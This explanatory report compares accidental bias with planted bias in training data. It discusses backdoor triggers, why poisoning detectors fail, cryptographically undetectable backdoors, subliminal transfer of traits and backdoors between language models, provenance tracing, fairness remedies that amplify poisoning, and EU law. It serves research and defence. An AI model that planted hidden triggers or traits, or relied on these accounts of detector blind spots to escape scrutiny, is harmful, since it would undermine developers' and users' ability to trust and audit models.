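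Nightshade's developers demonstrated the effect on models they had trained themselves. Demonstrating it on a commercial generator is much harder, because outsiders do not know whether the altered pictures reached the training data or survived resizing and filtering. An odd picture of a dog is weak evidence, since generators made odd pictures before Nightshade existed.

The Reddit forum r/poison belongs to the same kind of protest, and there too people could easily mistake a search result for successful poisoning. A screenshot of a chatbot repeating a false post does not show that the post changed the model, because the chatbot may have found the post through search. In the most famous case of a chatbot misled by Reddit, in May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza. Journalists traced the advice to a Reddit user's old joke, which was not part of a protest.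 The system had found the joke through search, not training, and summarised it as if it were serious.

### Placing the cases

"Propaganda", "manipulation" and "poisoning" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Whether material discloses its source, whether it misleads and whether it is meant to affect training are separate questions. Official news can be open about its source and still leave out whatever embarrasses the government, while a hidden advertisement can be accurate. Nightshade counts as data poisoning, but on present evidence Chinese state media does not. The Pravda network would also count if its operators are trying to influence model training as well as search results, but nobody outside the network has established that they are.

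| Case | Intent | Openness about the source | Truth of the content | Aimed at | Where there is evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-coordinated media | Win support for the government | Mixed: an official app, but also scripted articles in commercial newspapers | Selective; accuracy unknown | People | Training: an experiment on an open model, and a matching pattern in commercial ones |
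| Independent news sites that block crawlers | Keep their work from AI companies | Open | Adds nothing, but removes independent reporting | AI companies | The mix of state media in English web corpora |
| Pravda network | Spread pro-Kremlin claims | Low: republishes other people's material on its own sites | Includes many false claims | Probably models | Search |
| Companies seeking recommendations | Sell products | From signed pages to invented customers | Can be true, exaggerated or false | People and models | Search |
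| Nightshade | Deter training without permission | The tool is public, but the change to each picture is hidden | Accurate to a viewer, misleading to a model | Models | Training, in its makers' experiments |

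## Whether accidental and planted bias can be told apart

Planted bias differs from accidental bias in intent, which the examples in a dataset do not record. An accident and an attack can produce identical datasets, and when they do, no test of the data or the model can tell which occurred. In practice, planted data often have distinctive patterns, because an attacker wants a particular effect and has limited ways of getting it. Detection methods rely on those patterns, so they fail when an attacker avoids them or an accident produces them too.

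### A trigger is one more feature of the data

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a planted trigger is a feature of the data, and that planted examples should not be thought of as foreign objects in an otherwise ordinary dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an example, such as whether a photograph shows a cat's ears. A trigger fits this definition because a photograph either contains it or does not. A classifier learns to use whatever features go with a label, planted or not.

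To show how natural a trigger can look, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They kept the correct label, "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when someone added a hat to it. Similar training pictures could also be supplied innocently, for example by an owner who dresses up their cats.

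Tennis balls have a similar effect on classifiers trained on the ordinary ImageNet, although nobody planted the association. Adding a ball to an unrelated picture can make such a classifier label the picture as "tennis ball", so anyone who knows this can use a ball as a trigger.

Such natural backdoors are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues found 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews. They concluded that the make-up of the training data was the main cause of natural backdoors.

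Tao and colleagues called these backdoors natural because the models came from sources such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and had supposedly been trained on clean data. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on where the models came from, and nothing about the word "tomatoes" itself rules out deliberate poisoning.

### What detectors assume

Because nothing marks a trigger as planted, every detection method has to assume something about attackers or about clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues compared several methods on eight attacks against small image classifiers. Without a defence, the classifiers correctly identified about 86 per cent of ordinary pictures, but only 11 to 76 per cent of pictures with the trigger, depending on the attack.

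Many methods assume that planted examples cluster apart from the rest. A neural network converts each example into a list of numbers, and the defender looks for a group whose lists are unusual. In one of the eight attacks, removing examples with such a method barely changed accuracy on triggered pictures, which was 19.7 per cent with the method and 19.9 per cent without it. An attacker who knows about the method can also design examples that blend in. Examples that nobody planted can form clusters too, as a few hundred documents in Chichewa would in a mostly English corpus.

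Some methods assume that the trigger is small, but a hat is not small, and an attacker can choose something even larger. Natural triggers can also be smaller than planted ones. Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9 per cent of a picture that made an ordinary ImageNet classifier assign 94 per cent of test pictures to one class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6 per cent of the picture.

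Another common assumption is that planted examples make a model worse at its ordinary task, as wrong labels usually do. In tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, a method that relies on this assumption raised accuracy on triggered pictures to between 82 and 86 per cent in seven of eight attacks, but only to 71 per cent in the eighth, where the planted pictures had correct labels. Accidental labelling mistakes also make a model worse, so a method that looks for harmful examples will find those too.

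Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 classifiers for each attack, each on a random half of the data. The assumption held in seven of the eight attacks. In the eighth, 5 per cent of the pictures were planted, and every random half contained so many that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero even though the attack worked extremely well. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead of half solved the problem. Removing the examples that scored highest on a related measure then raised accuracy on triggered pictures to between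 83 and 85 per cent in all eight attacks, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

This is good protection, but it does not identify an attack, because some examples will score highest in any dataset, even a clean one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, since a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger and would deserve attention first. That makes sense for a developer who wants a safe classifier, but it does not help an investigator find out whether anyone tampered with the data.

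### Why no test works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no single test can work for all data and all attacks. In its set-up, a coin toss decides whether a dataset is clean or contains planted examples, and a detector must classify it, so guessing is wrong 50 per cent of the time. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing, even if it is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

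If the number of possible examples, *X*, is finite but very large, the size of the training set, *N*, must be at least about:

*N* ≈ √(β*X* ln(1/2α))

Here α is the error rate the defender will accept, and β is the largest overlap allowed between clean and planted data, on a scale from 0 to 1. A black-and-white picture of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible forms. For an error rate of 10 per cent and an overlap of 0.001, the defender would need at least 10¹¹⁶ training pictures.

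An extreme case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and an attacker draws planted pictures only from a secret thousandth of them. No single planted picture looks unusual, so the only sign of the attack is that pictures repeat sooner than they would in clean data. Because there are so many possible pictures, even these repeats take an enormous number of draws to appear. Real photographs are far more predictable than this, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations, since their proof rules out only a universal test.

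A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without altering the data, so a clean dataset does not guarantee a model free of backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data but secretly chooses the random numbers it uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to its parameters and training data. The proof covers only simple types of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data are easier to detect.

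TrojAI, a research programme run by an American intelligence agency, spent several years developing ways to find backdoors in finished models. One of the most successful was trigger inversion, in which a program works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. This can find natural triggers as well as planted ones. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. They also consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs.

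### One planted document in 100,000

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if planted documents are rare. Suppose that one document in 100,000 is planted, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of planted documents and 1 per cent of the others. In a corpus of 100 million documents, it would flag:

- 990 of the 1,000 planted documents
- 999,990 of the 99,999,000 others

Only 990 of the 1,000,980 flagged documents are planted, or about one in 1,000. Someone reading one a minute would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all, and might not recognise the planted ones. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

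If anything, the example overstates how well a detector would do, because only about one token in 620,000 was planted in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. The same arithmetic applies to scanning finished models, most of which are probably clean. Yet Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defences had been tested only on models with backdoors, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

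A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If its false alarms were independent of the first detector's, about one in 11 documents flagged by both would be planted. In reality, both are likely to wrongly flag a badly translated page or a list of search terms.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

In the earlier examples, a sufficiently careful reader could at least find the trigger or the slanted passage. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, may leave nothing in the training data to find. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage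 points more often than before.

The effect probably depends on the two models' shared starting point. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues proved this result: if a student starts with the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and a nearly identical model can predict those numbers better by acquiring the same preference.

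Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. Gisler and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect was large only for dolphins and eagles. It was small for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

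Several other conditions matter:

- **The base model.** Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained another copy of Qwen on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent. A student from a different family, Nemotron, did not improve.
- **The training method.** Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that loved cats. A student named cats as its favourite 3 per cent of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87 per cent of the time when training was limited to a very small add-on called a rank-1 adapter.
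- **The amount of data.** With 500,000 different lists, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer by both methods. Repeating 10,000 lists many times was much less effective than using more lists.
- **The prompt.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with an instruction that it was ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time when tested with that instruction, but 0.9 per cent of the time when told it was Qwen. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

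The title of Nief and colleagues' paper refers to LoRA, the family of training methods that includes the rank-1 adapter, but Feng and colleagues' result with 500,000 lists shows that the effect does not require LoRA. They reported each method at the training speed that produced the strongest preference, so the 87 per cent figure does not show how strong the preference usually is.

Backdoors can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on lists of numbers the teachers generated. The students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. A student trained on only the numbers needed 50 times as many lists, and it reached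 17.0 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent. This method would therefore be inefficient for an attacker who can only publish text.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can get around the need for a shared base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related attack that works across different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data. But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often spot faint traces of the preference in that data, and these traces may explain how the preference passed between models.

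When subliminal learning happens, no one can tell by reading the data whether there is a bias, let alone whether anyone intended it. A developer who innocently used a slightly biased model to write exercises could produce the same text as a saboteur. Knowing which model wrote the text would help, because the developer could then test that model directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

Egan and colleagues look for a trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher model write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each, and record how the parameters change. A trait should change the parameters by a similar amount every time, while the changes from task skills should vary. Dividing the average change in each direction by its variance therefore gives the trait a high score. If a trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to three changes and a skill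 contributes 1, 3 and 8, the skill's average is four times as large, but the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.5.

The researchers then exaggerate the change that stands out and see what the model starts to talk about. In their tests, this revealed the hidden animal preferences. However, the method always singles out some change, whether or not it reflects a trait, and it requires several datasets already known to come from the same teacher.

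### Clues to intent

In the base-rate example, the odds that a document is planted are 1 to 99,999 before the test. A flag is 99 times as likely for a planted document as for an unplanted one, so it improves the odds to about 1 to 1,010. A further independent clue that is 1,000 times as common among planted documents as among others would make the odds roughly even. A single document is unlikely to supply such a clue, but a group of documents may.

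If hundreds of flagged pages on different sites turn out to have the same owner, coincidence becomes less likely, but its probability is not negligible, because a single website supplies more than half of the documents in many of the smaller collections that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined. Repeated phrasing is also inconclusive, because news agencies, press releases and machine translation all spread the same sentences across many sites. Repetition helped Waight and colleagues trace state-scripted news only because they already had articles known to come from government scripts.

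Timing can be stronger evidence of planted bias. If several domains changed hands after appearing in a dataset that lists web addresses, and then all began to carry praise for the same product, an accident would be an unlikely explanation. A single change of ownership is weak evidence, since people buy expired domains for many reasons.

A strange cue alone proves little, as the "tomatoes" example shows. It is stronger evidence of planting when the behaviour it triggers is also odd and useful to somebody. One planted backdoor made a model reveal its prompt after ten repetitions of a rare Japanese punctuation mark, which ordinary writing is very unlikely to teach. An accidental association is quite plausible when the cue is a politician's name or a dialect.

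A careful attacker who varies the wording, uses many accounts and posts over several months will leave fewer of these clues, so their absence is weak evidence that the bias was accidental. The clues can also show that posts were coordinated without showing why. Charities that ask supporters to post the same appeal are trying to reach people, as are most propagandists. Text that no human reader would want, such as a phrase followed by gibberish on hundreds of pages, is better evidence that someone was targeting models.

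The best evidence usually comes from records outside the dataset that show who supplied the data, what instructions they received and who paid for it. Such records would also help show whether slant that comes from a developer was deliberate. Bladon and Bent could measure Qwen's preference for China, but could not tell whether it was a policy or a side effect. The instructions given to the people who wrote and rated the training examples might show which it was.

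### Tracing an answer to its source

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can search it for the text behind an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known tool for this, which comes from Olmo's developer. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them by relevance.

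It can do this quickly because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Even in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, this takes about 43 steps.

Exact matching, which OLMoTrace uses, misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

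A match also shows only that the words were in the corpus, not that they caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and a model can learn to prefer Boeing to Airbus without repeating any sentence it has read. A preference acquired through subliminal learning would have no matching text. To test for cause, researchers have to retrain the model without the suspected documents. Khaddaj and colleagues could train 100,000 small classifiers, but nobody is going to pretrain a large language model even a hundred times to investigate one answer.

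Outsiders cannot take the first step with a closed model, which is to search its training corpus, because they do not have the corpus. They can check whether the model has memorised a phrase they already suspect, but they cannot discover a source they have not thought of. Publishing the model's parameters does not solve this. Reese and colleagues note that organisations often use models from other suppliers and can see little or none of the training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

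### What the model, the data and the records can settle

If a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of kettle, anyone who can question it can measure the slant and check whether it depends on particular words, although they will miss any trigger they don't think to try. Someone with the training data can also count the passages that favour the brand and see whether they share wording or a source. With enough computing power, they can train a model without those passages to find out whether the passages caused the slant.

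Investigators who traced a model's preference for a product to particular training passages still would not know whether satisfied customers or the maker's marketing staff wrote them. To find out, they would need evidence such as account records, page histories and contracts. Even if they identified every writer, the purpose might remain unclear, because the staff may have been writing for shoppers and never thought about chatbots. An email or a witness could establish what the staff intended, which a better detector could not do.

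## Which remedies work against each, and where they conflict

A developer can often reduce a slant without knowing whether it was accidental or planted, for example by training a chatbot to treat two parties alike. The cause matters more for remedies that change the data, and some remedies for accidental bias make a model easier to poison.

### Adding data and correcting labels

More data helps most when the training set has too little of the right kind. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, balancing the male and female sentences in a small corpus reduced stereotypes. Genuine text can also dilute planted text. In the earlier example of two products, 250 planted comparisons had much less effect against 1,000 genuine ones than against 100. Dilution does not work against a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the developer does not know what text to add.

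Correcting labels works when someone can tell which ones are wrong. New annotators can replace prejudiced labels and catch a planted picture of a dog labelled "cat". They cannot fix data that is accurate but records the wrong thing, such as the hospital's bills, or a planted preference between two good products, because no label is wrong in that case.

### Records and limits on sources

Knowing where data came from helps with both accidental and planted bias. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warns that data from third parties may be inaccurate by accident or by design. It advises developers to log the origin of their data in a database that people can add to but not alter. It also advises them to store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the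 file, and to have whoever revises the data sign the new version.

An attacker can buy expired web domains that appear in a published dataset and replace their content. Developers can detect the change if the dataset's makers recorded hashes of the original pages. However, pages also change for innocent reasons, and a developer who rejected every changed page would lose those too. A hash or signature also cannot show that the original was accurate or balanced.

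The agencies also advise developers to use only authoritative sources as far as possible. This would keep out much planted text, but also text by people who mostly write informally, including many writers of African American English. A government's newspapers might well count as authoritative and be allowed in.

A developer with good records of its sources can limit how much text comes from any one of them. This cap works against a propagandist with a single large website, but not against comments spread over thousands of sites. It can also discard much of the text available in a small language. Suppose one news portal supplies 600 of a language's 1,000 documents, and many small sites supply the rest. If no site may provide more than 10 per cent of the final collection, the developer can keep only 44 of the portal's documents, and 444 in total.

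### Training a model to be consistent

Further post-training can reduce a slant without anyone finding the text that caused it. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference between companies in Graf and colleagues' experiments, and training can also target a particular slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to reduce covert political bias, which appears in a model's tone and effort rather than in the opinions it states. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to attack Islam in the same way, and instead offered a narrower critique full of caveats.

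The researchers measured this bias by giving models matching requests on 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and having GPT-5.5 judge the answers. A sentiment score measured how evenly the model's language treated the two sides, and a helpfulness score measured how fully it answered. They needed both because a model can treat the sides evenly by hedging so much that its answers are useless, or answer fully by writing whatever slanted propaganda a user requests.

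The training used about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning text on each subject, then rated Qwen's answers from 1 (closest to the left-leaning text) to 5 (closest to the right-leaning one). Answers rated 3 earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, so an evasive answer earned little even if it was balanced. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

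The table compares the trained model with its original version and three leading models. The last column comes from a separate public test of whether a model helps or refuses both sides of a dispute equally.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
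| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |

This is a large improvement from little training, but "helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name. The judge scored each answer separately and the researchers averaged the scores, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both. The even-handedness test is better evidence of equal treatment because it compares the two answers in each pair. Its prompts were also quite different from those used in training.

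Instructions alone were less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models a public Anthropic prompt asking for even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount.

Training of this kind should reduce a planted left-right slant as well as an accidental one, since the reward depends only on the answers, but Phan and colleagues did not test it on a poisoned model. It probably would not remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training prompts. The training also depends on the texts that define the two sides. If Gemini wrote a mild left-leaning text and an extreme right-leaning one, the midpoint between them would lean right, and Qwen would learn to treat it as balanced. The subjects were mostly American or Western. Each test was a single request and answer, so slant that builds up over a conversation could remain.

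Developers need to test a model's behaviour whichever remedy they choose, and an overall accuracy score is not enough. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that makes classifiers less fair while maintaining their overall performance. A developer would have to measure results separately for each group to notice the attack.

### Rare examples and planted ones

Developers often give a rare group's examples extra weight in training so that the majority does not dominate. Anything an attacker plants among those examples gets the extra weight too. Suppose a dataset has 9,500 majority examples and 500 minority examples, and an attacker adds 100 disguised as minority examples. The planted examples start with about 1 per cent of the total weight, but their share rises to 8.3 per cent (100/600 × 50 per cent) if the developer gives each group half of the weight. *Trustworthy AI Must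 Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a remedy like this can make the groups it is meant to help more vulnerable to attack.

Many datasets do not record who belongs to which group. Some methods therefore treat the examples that are hardest for a model to learn as the rare ones, and give them more weight. But some defences against poisoning try to delete much the same examples, because planted examples can also be rare and hard to learn.

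Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Like Oil and Water*, using datasets that contained rare groups and planted examples. One dataset had 4,795 pictures of land birds and water birds, with few water birds shown on land. A method called Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra copies of the pictures the first got wrong. When 1 per cent of the pictures carried a planted trigger and a wrong label, the method copied 98.5 per cent of the planted pictures, 94.6 per cent of the water birds on land and 5.0 per cent of the pictures from common groups. In the most extreme case, giving planted examples extra weight raised an attack's success rate from 0 to over 97 per cent.

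Deleting unusual examples caused the opposite problem. A defence called EPIc removes examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any others. In one test, it removed rare examples along with the planted ones, which lowered accuracy on the worst-served group from 55 to 41 per cent. Combining the two approaches did not solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop an attack deleted too many rare examples, and looser settings left enough planted ones for the weighting method to multiply.

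The attackers in these tests had an advantage because they knew which groups were easiest to learn and could design their examples accordingly. Still, the same conflict could easily arise elsewhere. In the census data that Bachoc and colleagues studied, women with high incomes were rare and hard to learn, so a defence that deletes hard-to-learn examples might well remove their records.

The conflict would ease if the developer knew which group each example belonged to and did not have to guess from its difficulty, though an attacker could still give planted records a false group. Some defences compare the training data with a small set of examples known to be clean, which could also help. That set would have to include the rare groups, or their members would look suspicious again.

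### A limit for every algorithm

Better algorithms cannot always avoid this problem. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studied classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people from two groups. It measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of "yes"; equal rates are known as demographic parity. In the paper's model, an adversary who knows the algorithm and all the data gains control of each training example with probability α and can replace it with anything.

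Let *P*₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and *P*₁ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that for any learning algorithm, there are problems where, with a probability of at least one half, the gap between the groups exceeds that of the best available classifier by at least:

min{α / (2*P*₀*P*₁(1 − α)), 1}

With 1 per cent corruption and a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, this is 0.01 / (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.106. For a group that makes up half the population, it is 0.01 / (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99), or about 0.020. The same amount of corruption can therefore add at least 10.6 percentage points of unfairness when the group is 5 per cent of the population, and at least 2.0 when it is half.

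In these cases the attack also reduces the classifier's accuracy by about 1 point, which might reveal it. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore also proved a result for attacks that do not reduce accuracy, where the minimum added gap is α/(2*P*₀), capped at 1.

| Smaller group's share | Added gap, 1% corruption | Added gap with no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 10.6 points | 10.0 points |
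| 1% | 51.0 points | 50.0 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points | 100 points |

The proof uses two possible worlds that the adversary makes indistinguishable. For example, a bank might have two rare kinds of applicant, A and B. In one world, every A is a reliable borrower from the smaller group and every B is an unreliable borrower from the larger group. In the other world, the descriptions are swapped. The adversary adds false records of both kinds until the corrupted data look the same in either world. Any algorithm must then make the same decisions in both worlds, so it will be wrong in at least one. More data does not help, because the adversary corrupts the same share of it.

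This is a very artificial worst case. In the example behind the proof, the algorithm can choose between only two classifiers. With a 5 per cent group, the fairer one already has a gap of 89.4 points, which the attack raises to 100. A classifier that approved everybody would have no gap, but the example excludes it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every problem, but does not predict how much unfairness an attack would add at a real bank.

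Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that, given enough data, some algorithms can keep the damage close to this minimum. To reduce the damage further, a developer has to reduce the share of data an attacker can control. The researchers therefore stress strict data collection, which matters most for small groups.

### Attacks on fairness constraints

Developers can also require a model to treat groups equally during training. This requirement, called a fairness constraint, can correct some accidental errors. Suppose a bank wrongly recorded a random third of one group's reliable borrowers as unreliable. Those still recorded as reliable are a random sample of all that group's reliable borrowers, so a model that approves the same share of recorded reliable borrowers in each group will, on average, approve the same share of the real ones. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine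 Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof by Blum and Stangl that, with unlimited data and certain errors of this kind, such a constraint can recover the best possible classifier.

An attacker introduces errors selectively. Chang and colleagues tested attacks on models trained with COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. The models had to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates for Black and white defendants, both among people who reoffended and among those who did not. The attacker could add genuine records, equal to 10 per cent of the clean data, but could not alter them.

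The table shows the gap in error rates on new, clean data. Each model faced an attack designed for its type.

| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 21 points | 26 points |
| Gap of at most 1 point on training data | 6 points | 37 points |
| No gap allowed on training data | 7 points | 53 points |

The fairness constraint worked well without an attack, but under attack it made the models less fair than having no constraint. The attacker had put most of the added records into the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common outcome. These records had little effect on the unconstrained model, which got nearly all of them wrong. They had more effect on the constrained model because they changed the error rate it had to equalise. It met the constraint partly by making more mistakes about white defendants, and its fairness on the training data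 did not carry over to new cases.

The attack depended on choosing the records carefully. When the researchers added the same number of records at random, the gap for the model with the 1-point limit was only 11 points. No relabelling or hash would have exposed the attack, since every record was genuine. But the researchers made the attacker's task easier by moving hard-to-predict records from the clean data into the pool the attacker could choose from. The attacker also knew the training data and the constraint, and 10 per cent is a lot of data to control.

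### Making some decisions at random

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* that a classifier can avoid much of the accuracy loss by making some decisions at random. With probability *p*, it ignores its usual answer and instead outputs yes with probability *q*. The developer can set *p* and *q* separately for each group.

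To see why this helps, suppose a group's share of the population is *r*. An adversary can change the group's apparent rate of "yes" by at most:

α / ((1 − α)*r* + α)

If 1 per cent of the training data is corrupted and a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the attack can shift that group's measured rate by up to 16.8 points. A classifier that was fair before the attack may then appear unfair, and switching to another fixed rule that appears fair could greatly reduce accuracy. Making some decisions at random allows a smaller correction, because changing 16.8 per cent of the decisions about 5 per cent of the population affects only 0.84 per cent of all decisions.

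How well this works depends on the definition of fairness. For demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α, which is the best any algorithm can do even without a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who should be approved, the loss can grow with √α, so reducing corruption a hundredfold may reduce the loss only tenfold. For equalized odds, the constraint that Chang and colleagues attacked, a small amount of corruption can cause a large loss even with randomness.

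This reply to Konstantinov and Lampert is mainly about accuracy. Blum and colleagues require the classifier to be fair on the corrupted data and then measure its accuracy on the real population, where it may still treat the groups unequally. Random decisions can also give two people with identical applications different answers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with biased data and poisoning in separate articles. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. *Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to check their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to address any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

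The European Commission's *Article 15* page treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity issue. Under the article, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work, and developers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. The article also covers one kind of accidental bias, which can arise when a system keeps learning after release and its biased outputs become part of its later inputs.

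Planted bias can fall under both Article 10 and Article 15, since Article 10 applies to bias whatever its cause. Article 15's rules on poisoning do not cover accidental skew, because it involves no attempt to alter a system. They presumably do not cover state news written only to persuade human readers either. A developer could also struggle to satisfy both articles, because deleting unusual records to stop poisoning may make the data less representative.

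Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that many of the technical standards are unfinished. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

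To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which already applies, permits its use when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data would do. The developer must keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it afterwards. Developers could then give known groups more weight without guessing who belongs to them. Article 4a also covers systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require their developers to look for bias.

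### Harm that nobody intended

Existing discrimination law also applies to decisions made with AI, and it can cover unintended harm because a rule's effects can make it unlawful even without a discriminatory motive. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for certain jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to doing the work. The Court held that good intentions did not make them lawful.

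One reason for this approach is that motives are hard to prove and make no difference to the person turned down. Another is that the organisation using a rule can usually change it. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how such a test might apply to AI. It predicted cost and did not use race, yet Black patients got less help without anyone having to intend it. A court applying the European test would ask whether predicting cost was necessary, which would be hard to argue because a less biased target existed.

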